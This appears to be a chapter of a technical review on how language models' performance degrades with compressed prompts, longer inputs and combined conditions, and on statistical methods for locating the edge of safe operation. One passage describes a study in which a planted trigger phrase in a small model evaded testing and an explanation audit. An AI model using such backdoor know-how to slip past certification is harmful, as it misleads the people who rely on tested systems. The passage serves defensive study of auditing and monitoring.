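One score can also show deterioration where another shows none. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight language models on five sets of questions while shortening either the question or the answer. To shorten questions, software first deleted small words such as "the", "in" and "and", then kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers, and finally only the first 15 of those. To shorten answers, the researchers left the question unchanged and told the model to write in the same clipped style.

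As maths word problems got shorter, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 90 percent to 74, 22, 6 and finally 0.4. Shortening the model's answers often did much less harm. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6 percent when it wrote freely and 87.8 percent at the first level of compression.

Adeyemi and colleagues also measured whether the meaning of each response had changed. They used a separate model to check whether the response and the original model's unconstrained response each followed from the other. They set the limit for deterioration at a 15-point fall in this two-way agreement and a 5-point fall in accuracy. Both scores crossed their limits in 60 of the 80 combinations of model, question set and type of compression. In all 60, agreement crossed no later than accuracy.

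The order, which looks like an early warning, was close to inevitable. In the 30 combinations that the paper reports individually, agreement always crossed at the first level of compression, so accuracy could not have crossed earlier. The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers required the responses to agree in only one direction, the order did not hold in 2 of the 60 cases. With cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, it did not hold in 36.

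Agreement also starts at 100 percent because the baseline compares each response with itself. Adeyemi and colleagues did not measure how often two unconstrained responses to the same question would disagree, so part of the fall may reflect ordinary rewording. They describe the fall as a change in the text and do not claim that the content changed. For GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers, agreement fell to 36 percent while accuracy held. A user who needs only the yes or no has lost nothing, but one who keeps the explanation for an audit might count the change as deterioration.

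A faulty baseline can hide a decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0 percent on a set of common-sense questions in full English, and 88.2 percent when the instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper notes that the lower score was affected by software that failed to extract some of the model's answers. A score of 1 percent cannot fall by 5 points, so no amount of compression would have counted as harmful on this criterion.

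### The dispute over emergent abilities

Most of the debate about jumps caused by the scoring method concerns improvements, where abilities appear as models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as cases where models perform no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain size, and then do much better.

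Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. If the probability of getting each step right rises smoothly with model size, a score that requires every step to be right can stay near zero and then climb steeply. When they replotted results using continuous measures, the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they still accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

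Du and colleagues looked for jumps against a different variable, the model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text during its initial training. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities emerge when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous measures are used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports that in small models, several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, broke from their trends together.

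The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. They still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's inner workings.

Lu and colleagues' experiment bears on the same question for declines, although it changes the model and not the conditions of use. In LLaMA2-7B, an older open model, accuracy on a multiple-choice exam stayed within 3 points of the original 46 percent until they had replaced 17 blocks, counting from the output end. By 19 blocks it had fallen sharply. The model's uncertainty over the four possible answers, a continuous measure, rose abruptly at the same point, so pass-or-fail scoring can't be the whole explanation.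 The change inside the model sped up there but didn't jump. The pattern of similarity between layers drifted from the original by about 0.006 per replaced block before that point and 0.016 after it.

When they started from the input end instead, accuracy began to fall immediately and kept falling. The same model, on the same exam, deteriorated suddenly in one direction and gradually in the other, so a tester who had tried only one direction would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

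### Input length

Input length is one of the easiest conditions to vary, and varying it has produced some of the best evidence on how language models' performance declines. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Several models now have context windows of a million tokens.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens (8K) to a million (1M). They covered seven abilities at these lengths, mostly with about 100 items per ability at each one. To summarise the decline, they compared each model's overall score for the range up to 128K with its score for the whole range:

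$$\text{relative decay} = \frac{S_{128\text{K}} - S_{1\text{M}}}{S_{128\text{K}}}$$

The mean decay was 24.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 8.5 percent, and GLM-4.7 with its reasoning mode off had the highest, at 60.5 percent. These figures understate the effect of length, because one of the three components of $S$ comes from tests at fixed lengths and is the same in both scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two components that depend on length fell by 33 and 35 percent, while the overall score fell by 26 percent.

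Up to 128K tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. They lost about as much going from 8K to 16K as from 64K to 128K, although the second step adds eight times as many tokens. "Linear" here means linear on a chart with a logarithmic length axis. On an ordinary axis, the decline would be steepest at the start.

Beyond 128K, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and some other models continued to decline gradually, losing between 5 and 15 points by 1M. The rest dropped suddenly. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 at 128K to 54.4 at 256K, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same range.

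Some of these cliffs appear because the input was longer than the model's window. The test software then cut out the middle of the text, along with anything the model needed from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results beyond 128K reflect both this truncation and genuine weakness in the models. Performance drops for the user either way, but anybody can look up the window's length in the model's documentation. The tests also measured nothing between 128K and 256K, so a steady decline across those 128,000 tokens would look the same as a sudden drop.

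The abilities declined at very different rates. GPT-5.2 scored 88 on retrieval (finding particular items in a text) for the range up to 128K and 47 for the full range. Its score for finding the passages that answer a question fell from 75 to 31, but it still scored 98 over the full range on learning a task from examples in the prompt. GLM-5 lost 81 percent of its question-answering score but none of its ability to learn from examples. Code understanding declined little in nearly all the models.

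Scoring may account for part of this. The question-answering test gives credit only if the model finds all the required passages, and the retrieval test requires the model to tell eight similar items apart and then produce an exact match. The graph-reasoning test gives partial credit. Huang and colleagues didn't rescore the strict tests more leniently, so we can't tell from their results how much of the steep decline comes from the $q^k$ effect.

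*LEAPS* found a similar divergence at shorter lengths. Between 8K and 128K, simple recall held fairly steady, while performance declined smoothly on tasks that required tracking a changing state. Those tasks chain many transformations, and missing one makes the answer wrong. In the worst cases, performance fell by 80 percent. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which gave Gemini 3.1 Pro scientific measurements at increasing resolution, found little or no decline on some kinds of question and an early, steep decline on others.

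Deterioration can begin very early. In *General Decision Models*, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 was already falling between 4K and 16K tokens. *Context Rot*, a report by the database software vendor Chroma, tested 18 earlier models and found that their performance became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks.

### A cliff in one small model

Wang, Min and Zou (2026) make the most precise claim of a sudden decline, in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a 128K context window, on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions and scored its answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures overlap with the correct answer. The average score fell from 0.556 when texts filled 40 percent of the window to 0.302 at 50 percent, and it did not recover at greater lengths. Five methods of locating the drop gave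 estimates between 41.8 and 45.0 percent of the window.

The five methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five used the same data and four shared a filter that limited them to peaks between 30 and 60 percent of the window. Some tenths of the window may also have held as few as 20 questions.

Wang and colleagues used each text at its natural length, which avoids the distortions of cutting and padding but means that longer texts also have different content. The long ones came from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. Scripts tend to be shorter than novels, so the material may have shifted from scripts to novels at around the length where the score fell.

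The standard deviation of the scores also rose, from 0.021 before the fall to 0.089 during it, which was too late to serve as a warning. Any group of scores that spans a fall from 0.556 to 0.302 will be widely spread. Even scores lying exactly on a straight line between those values would have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

Wang and colleagues explain the cliff partly by how the model encodes each token's position, and they report that this theory predicts a threshold at 49 percent of the window. But their formula multiplies a period of 62,832 tokens by a factor of 0.4 to 0.5, which gives 19 to 24 percent. They reach 49 percent only by leaving the factor out.

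The advice to keep inputs below 40 percent of a model's maximum may be sensible for Qwen2.5-7B on this task, but one small model is a poor basis for a general rule. Most of the 26 models in *ATLAS* declined steadily through the same range of lengths, with no sign of a shared sharp drop at around 55,000 tokens. Those models are mostly much larger, so both findings can be right.

### Newer models

The edge of the envelope has moved quickly. In one common test, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1M tokens and 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 between 512K and 1M. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3 percent between 512K and 1M and 100 percent between 256K and 512K, according to Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With a threshold of 95 percent,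 the whole window would now be inside the envelope for this task.

Harder tasks still show a decline. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, gives results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test in which the input is a long list of links between points. The model's score fell from 91.1 at 256K tokens to 79.4 at 1M when it had to follow links outward from a starting point, but it scored 97.5 at 1M when it only had to list the points that linked directly to a given one. The number of steps a question requires seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly reports that agents' success declines with the number of steps, not with the length of the context.

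## Why can the edge not be found by testing every condition?

More tests between 128K and 256K tokens would show exactly where performance drops for the models in *ATLAS*, but length is only one condition. Finding the whole edge also requires varying language, subject, formatting and many other conditions, both separately and in combination. Testing every combination would work if there were few of them, if each needed only a handful of trials, and if the testers knew which features to vary.

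### Too many combinations

If engineers describe a system's conditions by ten factors with five levels each, they have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, conditions to test. The edge along one factor can also move when the others change, as it did for good and poor scans in the contract example. To trace the edge along document length alone, the engineers would have to locate it once for each of the 1,953,125 combinations of the other nine factors.

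Software testers have a standard shortcut called combinatorial testing. In its most common form, pairwise testing, they choose a set of tests in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them at once, so a small set can cover them all. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives bounds on the size of such sets. For ten factors at five levels, the lower figure in each range is a proven minimum and the higher one is the size of the smallest set known at the time.

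| Combinations to cover | Tests required |
|---|---|
| Every pair of factors | 29 to 36 |
| Every three factors | 145 to 185 |
| Every four factors | 725 to 1,245 |
| All ten factors | 9,765,625 |

A pairwise set of 36 tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular levels coincide. There are 15,000 combinations of three levels, and 36 tests can include at most 4,320 of them. The set therefore leaves at least 71 percent of these combinations untested, even though a fault in any one of them would affect 78,125 conditions.

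Testers accept this because ordinary programs seldom fail that way. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the premise that most faults involve only a few parameters. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, single values caused about 40 percent of failures, pairs another 30 percent, and three or fewer parameters almost 90 percent altogether. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses the method on self-driving cars, but warns that a fault may occur only when more factors combine than the tests cover.

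A programmer's mistake often causes a failure only when a few explicit conditions occur together, such as a long file name and a full disk. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, because almost any part of the input can affect the output. Researchers have adapted combinatorial testing anyway. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures a data set by the share of valid combinations it contains. Continuous factors such as brightness must first be divided into levels, so the method misses an edge between two levels. For applications built on language models, *STELLAR* (2026) rules out full coverage because the number of combinations grows too fast. One of its baselines is a test set that covers every combination of any four features.

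In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much such shortcuts miss. They asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, including blur and compression, and the wording in five ways, including typos and misread characters, each at four strengths. That gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one picture change with one wording change. They ran all 440, so they could check what any smaller set of these tests would have caught.

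Two of the models were versions of Qwen. They got 26 to 29 percent of the questions they had answered correctly in original form and under all 40 single changes wrong under at least one combination of changes. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question was slightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests failed, so affected questions failed, on average, in at most about nine of their 400 combinations. Failures this rare would barely change an average over all the tests.

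Testing the strongest version of every combination took 25 tests per question, and 11 to 14 percent of the questions that passed still failed under some other condition. This was partly because a stronger setting did not always include the changes made by a weaker one. For example, a weak set of typos sometimes damaged a word that a strong set left alone. Pairwise sets, also of 25 tests, caught only 53 to 57 percent of the affected questions. With the same number of tests, running the strongest combinations first caught 65 to 68 percent, and an order based on where other models had failed caught about 80 percent. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 percent recurred, so chance explains little of the gap.

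Another approach is to predict the results of combinations that nobody has tested. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran every test with one or two changes on five image and text classifiers, then trained a statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. With three kinds of change at five severities, they ran 91 tests and predicted 125. The overall error was below 7 percent, but it reached 10.9 percentage points where all three changes were severe. An error that large could easily put a 95 percent accuracy threshold in the wrong place.

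Ten factors, each with a normal setting and four degrees of severity, would need 761 such tests, which is feasible. The prediction still depends on combinations of three or more factors behaving as the pairs suggest. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that it can be wrong when they don't, and recommend using some of the available tests for three-factor combinations. Their method also predicts accuracy averaged over many inputs, so it could not identify the individual questions that Wan and Wang found.

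### Most conditions are near a limit

When there are many factors, conditions in which all of them are moderate are rare, although engineers tend to picture such conditions as typical. If each of the ten factors is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the conditions fill a ten-dimensional cube. For any one factor, 90 percent of the range is more than 0.05 from both ends. The share of the cube that is this far from the ends of all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. The other 65 percent lies within 0.05 of some face, compared with 10 percent for one factor and 19 percent for two. If the engineers test only the middle half of every range, they cover about 0.1 percent of the cube.

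The five-level grid is even more lopsided. Of its 9,765,625 conditions, 99.4 percent have at least one factor at its highest or lowest level, and only 59,049 have none.

A face of the cube is only the end of a range the engineers chose, and the system may work well there. The calculation also treats all conditions as equally common, whereas real use clusters around ordinary values. Even so, if each factor is near a limit in only 1 percent of uses, independently of the others, nearly 10 percent of uses are near at least one limit. When difficulties tend to occur together, as when old contracts are both long and badly scanned, fewer uses are near a limit, but those uses are harder.

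For the same geometric reason, locating the edge precisely takes a very large number of tests. With ten factors, a million evenly spaced tests cover only about four levels of each. Halving the distance between tests along every axis multiplies their number by about 1,024, so adaptive search is designed to place tests near the suspected edge instead of spreading them evenly. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem with traffic scenarios. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports interviews with 13 practitioners at seven companies in Sweden and concludes that no single method of finding the dangerous scenarios is enough.

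### Rare failures

Even a single condition can take an impractical number of trials. If a system fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any $p$ that would have made this outcome less than 5 percent likely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

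Three hundred tests with no failures show that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Showing a rate below 1 percent separately in each of the 9,765,625 conditions would take 2.9 billion tests with no failures.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the mix of cases the tests came from. The contract reader always misreads handwritten amendments. If these appear in 0.5 percent of contracts, a random sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of containing none of them, and the engineers would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent without having found the problem.

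In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that lives depend on. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

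One way around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over successive fixes. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another proposal was to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. Testing can't show that versions fail independently either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably never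 reveal it.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly. A program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input could meet the same target after 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because such a program isn't a real-time system, but many uses of AI resemble it, since a company can run thousands of copies of a contract reader at once. Checking the answers then becomes the bottleneck. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per contract, checking three million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

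Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Engineers who have to claim higher reliability need evidence from outside the test.

Past experience can supply some of the evidence. If the engineers can treat an earlier version's record as equivalent to $m$ clean tests, the bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean new tests falls to roughly $3/(n+m)$. With 2.7 million clean uses of the earlier version, they would need only 300,000 new tests to claim a rate below one in a million. The new tests alone would support only a rate below one in 100,000, so the rest of the claim depends on the two versions being alike. That is hard to establish for a retrained model, because its behaviour may have changed anywhere.

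The structure of the surrounding system can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The No Entry sign detector that Pai analyses has a lenient target because pilots also look for the signs. Its safety analysis classes a lost alert as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a rate of one in 1,000 flight hours. Showing that the detector meets its share of that allowance, two misses in 10,000 taxi operations, would take about 15,000 operations without a miss. The looser limit for single images is easier to test, but it assumes that misses are independent, so Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs also applies.

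For conventional aircraft software, regulators mostly require a rigorous development process instead of relying on failure probabilities. This is harder with a learned system. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a system's behaviour comes essentially from data, not instructions, so a reviewer cannot find the mistake in a line of code.

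### Features that never appear in the tests

This arithmetic assumes that the tests sample the conditions that matter. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that if some feature never appears in the tests, no number of tests is enough. Their separation theorem concerns two models and the certification distribution, the mix of inputs that testers use to approve a system.

The proof constructs the two models. Let the first one classify an input $x$ by whether a score $s(x)$ is positive or negative. Now take a feature $v(x)$ that is dormant, meaning that it equals zero for every input in the certification distribution. The second model uses the score

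$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x)$$

where $W$ is a large number. Whenever $v$ is zero, the extra term disappears and the models give identical scores. They therefore have the same accuracy, the same confidence and the same errors on any test set from that distribution, however large. A check based on those results is exactly as likely to raise an alarm about one model as about the other.

Once the system is in use, some inputs arrive with $v = 1$, and the second model adds $W$ to their scores. If $W$ is 8, an input that scored −3 scores 5 and gets the opposite answer. In a demonstration on artificial data with $W$ at 8, the first model was right 82 percent of the time after the feature appeared, and the second was right 41 percent of the time. For the contract reader, $v$ might stand for handwriting. If one model ignores handwriting and the other takes any handwritten mark to cancel the clause beside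 it, no test on typed contracts could distinguish them.

The theorem has an approximate version for almost dormant features. In that case, the models' test results differ slightly, and enough testing would reveal the difference. But if the feature appears in one input in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Mathematically, this is little more than the observation that two functions can agree on one set of inputs and differ outside it. It proves that such a feature can exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that models in use typically contain one. They do show that an attacker can plant one. Their tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B missed the trigger phrase, which produced the attacker's chosen answer 99 percent of the time after it was planted in a fifth of one class of training messages. Without the planting, the phrase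 produced that answer 39 percent of the time.

The theorem also covers only evidence about a model's outputs on the certification distribution. A tester who adds a few handwritten contracts is testing outside that distribution and may find the problem in an afternoon, though the hard part is thinking to include handwriting.

Methods that read a model's internals are also exempt. In the artificial example, anyone inspecting the second model's weights would see an 8 attached to a feature that is always zero. Reading a large network is much harder. The explanation audit of Qwen missed the planted phrase because none of the messages in the audit contained it. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits by the vendor or by a third party with access.

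Monitors that watch the system in use are exempt too, because they can detect the feature when it arrives. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that needs no correct answers for comparison. Its readings tracked the true error rate fairly well on Telegram messages (rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 is perfect) and better on Reddit posts (0.90), but each figure comes from only a handful of months or years.

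### What "before failures occur" can mean

Suppose the engineers overcame all of this and the contract reader met its threshold at every length they tried, up to 80 pages. They would know that those lengths are inside the envelope, but the edge could be at 81 pages or at 800. To put an upper limit on it, they would have to find a length at which the pass rate is below the threshold. One misread contract wouldn't be enough, since a 95 percent threshold allows one in twenty.

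Finding the edge before failures occur may still be possible, depending on which of three aims people have in mind. Often they mean before failures in real use. Testers can then make the system fail as often as they like in a simulator or on old contracts whose correct readings they already know. How much this teaches them about real use depends on how closely the test resembles it.

People sometimes try to find the edge before severe failures occur by watching for mild ones. A company might investigate when its contract reader starts getting date formats wrong, before it misses a termination clause. This works if the mild errors have the same cause as the severe ones and come first. The company would get no warning from a model that handled dates perfectly and then overlooked a handwritten cancellation.

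The hardest aim is to find the edge without any failure, even in a test. Engineers then have to predict it from measurements inside the envelope. To do this, they need a quantity that changes as the edge gets closer and a reason to trust its trend. Flutter engineers have both, though Lind's experiment showed how late the trend can appear.

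## How can tests be steered towards the edge when conditions are numbers?

When conditions are numbers, such as page counts or distances, testers can use each result to decide where to test next. They can then skip most of the condition space, because tests far inside or far outside the envelope reveal little about where its edge is.

### Bisection

*ATLAS* uses eight lengths, from 8K to 1M tokens. Suppose a model passes at 8K, fails at 1M and only gets worse in between. A tester first tries 64K, near the middle of the list. If the model passes, the edge is at a longer length, so the tester tries 256K. If the model fails there, the tester tries 128K. With this method, called bisection, three tests are always enough to find which two neighbouring lengths the edge lies between. For Claude Opus 4.5 and a threshold of 60 points, those lengths would be 128K and 256K.

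Each test halves the remaining range, so three more would narrow it from 128,000 tokens to 16,000. Starting from the full range, ten tests would locate the edge to within 1,000 tokens, whereas testing at 1,000-token intervals would take almost a thousand tests.

Bisection is reliable only if performance never recovers once it has fallen. Suppose a model passes at every length up to 64K, fails at 128K, passes again at 256K and 512K, and fails at 1M. The tester tries 64K, 256K and 512K, sees three passes, and correctly reports an edge between 512K and 1M, but misses the failure at 128K. Bisection took five tests, including those at the two ends, so testing all eight lengths would have revealed the failure with only three more.

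### Noisy results

Each of these tests is really a batch of runs, and its pass rate varies by chance. With 200 runs and a true pass rate of 80 percent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and the true rate at some length is 82. There is about one chance in five that the measured rate will be below 80. The tester would then search only shorter lengths, find that the model passes at all of them, and place the edge just below the length where the mistake happened. If performance falls by 5 points with each doubling of length, the true edge is only about a third further on. If it falls by 1 point per doubling, the true edge is at four times the length.

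Perception researchers have a similar problem when they look for the faintest sound or pattern that a person can detect, because people's answers vary from trial to trial. They plot the chance of a correct answer against the strength of the signal, which usually gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. By fitting the whole curve at once, they can use every trial to estimate the threshold. A version for a model that gets worse with length is

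$$p(x) = \frac{a}{1+e^{(x-m)/s}}$$

where $x$ is length measured in doublings, $a$ is the pass rate on very short inputs, $m$ is the midpoint of the decline and $s$ is how gradual it is. The curve crosses a threshold $t$ at

$$x = m + s\,\ln\!\left(\frac{a}{t}-1\right)$$

This formula shows why the edge is hard to locate when the threshold is high. If $t$ is 95 percent and $s$ is one doubling, raising the estimate of $a$ from 96 to 97 percent increases the estimated length at the edge by about 60 percent. If $a$ is below 95 percent, the model never meets the standard, so there is no edge.

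Perception researchers often choose trials with an adaptive staircase. They make the task harder after a success and easier after a failure, so the difficulty hovers around the level where the person succeeds half the time. To aim at a higher success rate, they wait for $n$ successes in a row before making the task harder. The staircase then settles where $p^n = 0.5$, with $p$ the chance of success on each trial. For three successes, $p$ is about 79 percent. Aiming at 95 percent requires 14 successes in a row, so the difficulty rises very slowly near that threshold. The staircase also assumes, as bisection does, that performance only falls as the task gets harder.

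### Gaussian processes

With two axes the edge is a line, and with three it is a surface. Bisecting along one axis for every combination of the others would take too long, so testers need to learn something about neighbouring conditions from each result as well.

A surrogate model, a cheap statistical model of the system's performance, makes this possible. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate $\mu(c)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ for the performance at every condition $c$, tested or not. Its user has to specify how closely performance at two conditions should be related, often with a formula such as

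$$k(c,c') = v\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the conditions and $v$ is the variance before any tests. The length scale $\ell$ determines how far apart two conditions must be before a result at one tells the tester little about the other. Software usually estimates it from the results, often with a separate value for each axis, since ten pages and ten degrees are not comparable distances.

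Suppose the tester's initial guess is $m$ everywhere, and a test at $c_1$ gives the result $y$ with noise variance $n$. The estimates become

$$\mu(c) = m + \frac{k(c,c_1)}{v+n}\,(y-m), \qquad \sigma^2(c) = v - \frac{k(c,c_1)^2}{v+n}$$

Close to $c_1$, the uncertainty shrinks, and the estimate moves most of the way to the result if the noise is small. Far from $c_1$, $k$ is almost zero, so the estimate and uncertainty barely change. Later tests update the estimates in the same way.

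### Level set estimation

The edge is a level set of the performance function, so finding it is called level set estimation. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) sets out a procedure that most later work builds on or uses for comparison.

The tester starts with a list of candidate conditions. For each one, the surrogate gives a confidence interval, $\mu(c) \pm \beta\sigma(c)$, where $\beta$ is a number such as 2 or 3. The tester keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that condition, so the interval never widens. The condition counts as inside the envelope if the whole interval is above the threshold, and outside if it is all below. Otherwise it remains undecided.

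The next test goes to the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity. If its range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the threshold is $t$, the ambiguity is

$$\min(u-t,\; t-l)$$

This value is large when the range extends far on both sides of the threshold. After the test, the tester updates the surrogate and repeats the process until every condition is decided.

Here is one round for the contract reader, with a threshold of 95 percent and $\beta = 2$. The estimates come from drawing straight lines between the six tested cells, and the uncertainties are invented.

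| Condition | Estimate | Range before test | Ambiguity | Range after test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pages, good scan | 98.0 | 96.0 to 100.0 | inside | inside |
| 80 pages, good scan | 95.8 | 93.4 to 98.2 | 1.6 | 93.4 to 97.5 |
| 120 pages, good scan | 94.2 | 91.2 to 97.2 | 2.2 | 91.2 to 94.7 |
| 30 pages, poor scan | 93.0 | 90.0 to 96.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 to 96.0 |
| 120 pages, poor scan | 80.7 | 72.7 to 88.7 | outside | outside |

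The most ambiguous condition is 120 pages with a good scan, so the engineers run 400 such contracts, and 92 percent pass. The estimate falls to 92.9 percent and its whole range is now below 95, so the condition counts as outside the envelope. The result also lowers the estimate for 80 pages from 95.8 to 95.3 percent, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two lengths and none between good and poor scans. The 80-page contracts are still undecided and now the most ambiguous, so the engineers test them next. They don't test 30-page good scans or 120-page poor ones, which are already classified.

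Testers can save effort by tolerating small errors. With a tolerance of 1 point, the 30-page poor scans would already count as outside, because their range extends only 1 point above the threshold. Gotovos and colleagues prove that their procedure finishes and that, with a probability the tester chooses, it classifies every condition correctly to within the tolerance. The proof assumes that the true performance function behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process the tester specified.

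In trials on chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich and on delays in reaching 1,568 internet servers, the procedure did about as well as the straddle, an older rule that is almost identical but doesn't keep the overlap of earlier intervals. Both clearly beat a rule that always tests where uncertainty is greatest, because that rule also tests conditions far from the threshold.

Planning 30 tests at a time worked nearly as well as choosing them one by one, which helps testers who can run many copies of an AI system at once. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the tests are, not on their results, so the tester can lower the uncertainty around each planned test before running it, then choose the next. This spreads the tests out. Taking the 30 most ambiguous conditions works badly because they tend to be close together.

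Some testers define the edge relative to the system's best performance, for example as 74 percent of its peak. They then have to find the peak too, and Gotovos and colleagues needed noticeably more tests to reach high accuracy this way. A simple adaptation of the straddle got stuck on a wrong estimate of the peak.

Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) describe a variant that chooses the tests expected to confirm the largest region above the threshold, which suits a maker who wants a large demonstrated envelope more than an exact edge. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, lets the tester use more resources to get a less noisy measurement, as the engineers would by running more contracts at one length.

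### Single runs that pass or fail

The procedure above treats each result as a number with a known amount of noise, which is reasonable for the pass rate of 400 contracts. A single contract only passes or fails. For such results, testers can give the surrogate a hidden score $f(c)$ that may take any value, and convert it to a probability with

$$p(c) = \Phi(f(c))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0 means a pass rate of 50 percent and a score of 1.645 means 95 percent. This also prevents the surrogate from predicting pass rates above 100 percent.

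A single test result is very noisy. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied perception tasks in which people who can't detect the signal still guess correctly half the time. So pass rates run from 50 to 100 percent, and the researchers placed the threshold at 75. At that threshold, a single result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.43, almost as large as the 0.5 range of pass rates.

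The straddle was among the best rules tried with two axes, but with eight it did worse than spreading the tests evenly. A Gaussian process is least certain at the outer limits of the condition space, where points have neighbours on only one side, and with many axes most of the space is near a limit. Each pass or fail reduces that uncertainty only slightly, so the rules keep placing tests there. In a six-axis problem, one rule based only on the point being tested placed 99 percent of its tests near a limit, compared with 47 percent for evenly spread tests.

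Letham and colleagues got better results by considering the whole map. For each candidate test, they calculated how the estimated envelope would change if the run passed and if it failed, and weighted the two changes by their probabilities. One of their rules chooses the test with the largest expected change in the envelope's size. The calculation usually takes less than a second, and rules of this kind gave the best results when there were many axes. They also recommend comparing any new rule with evenly spread tests, which much of the earlier work had not done.

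Testers also have to decide how many times to run each condition. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) simulated a controller that balances a pendulum using a camera's estimates of its angle and speed. They asked how inaccurate those estimates could be before the controller failed more than 10 percent of the time. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 441 combinations of errors, 4.41 million in all, to get a reference answer. A Gaussian process found most of the safe region with 5,000 simulations.

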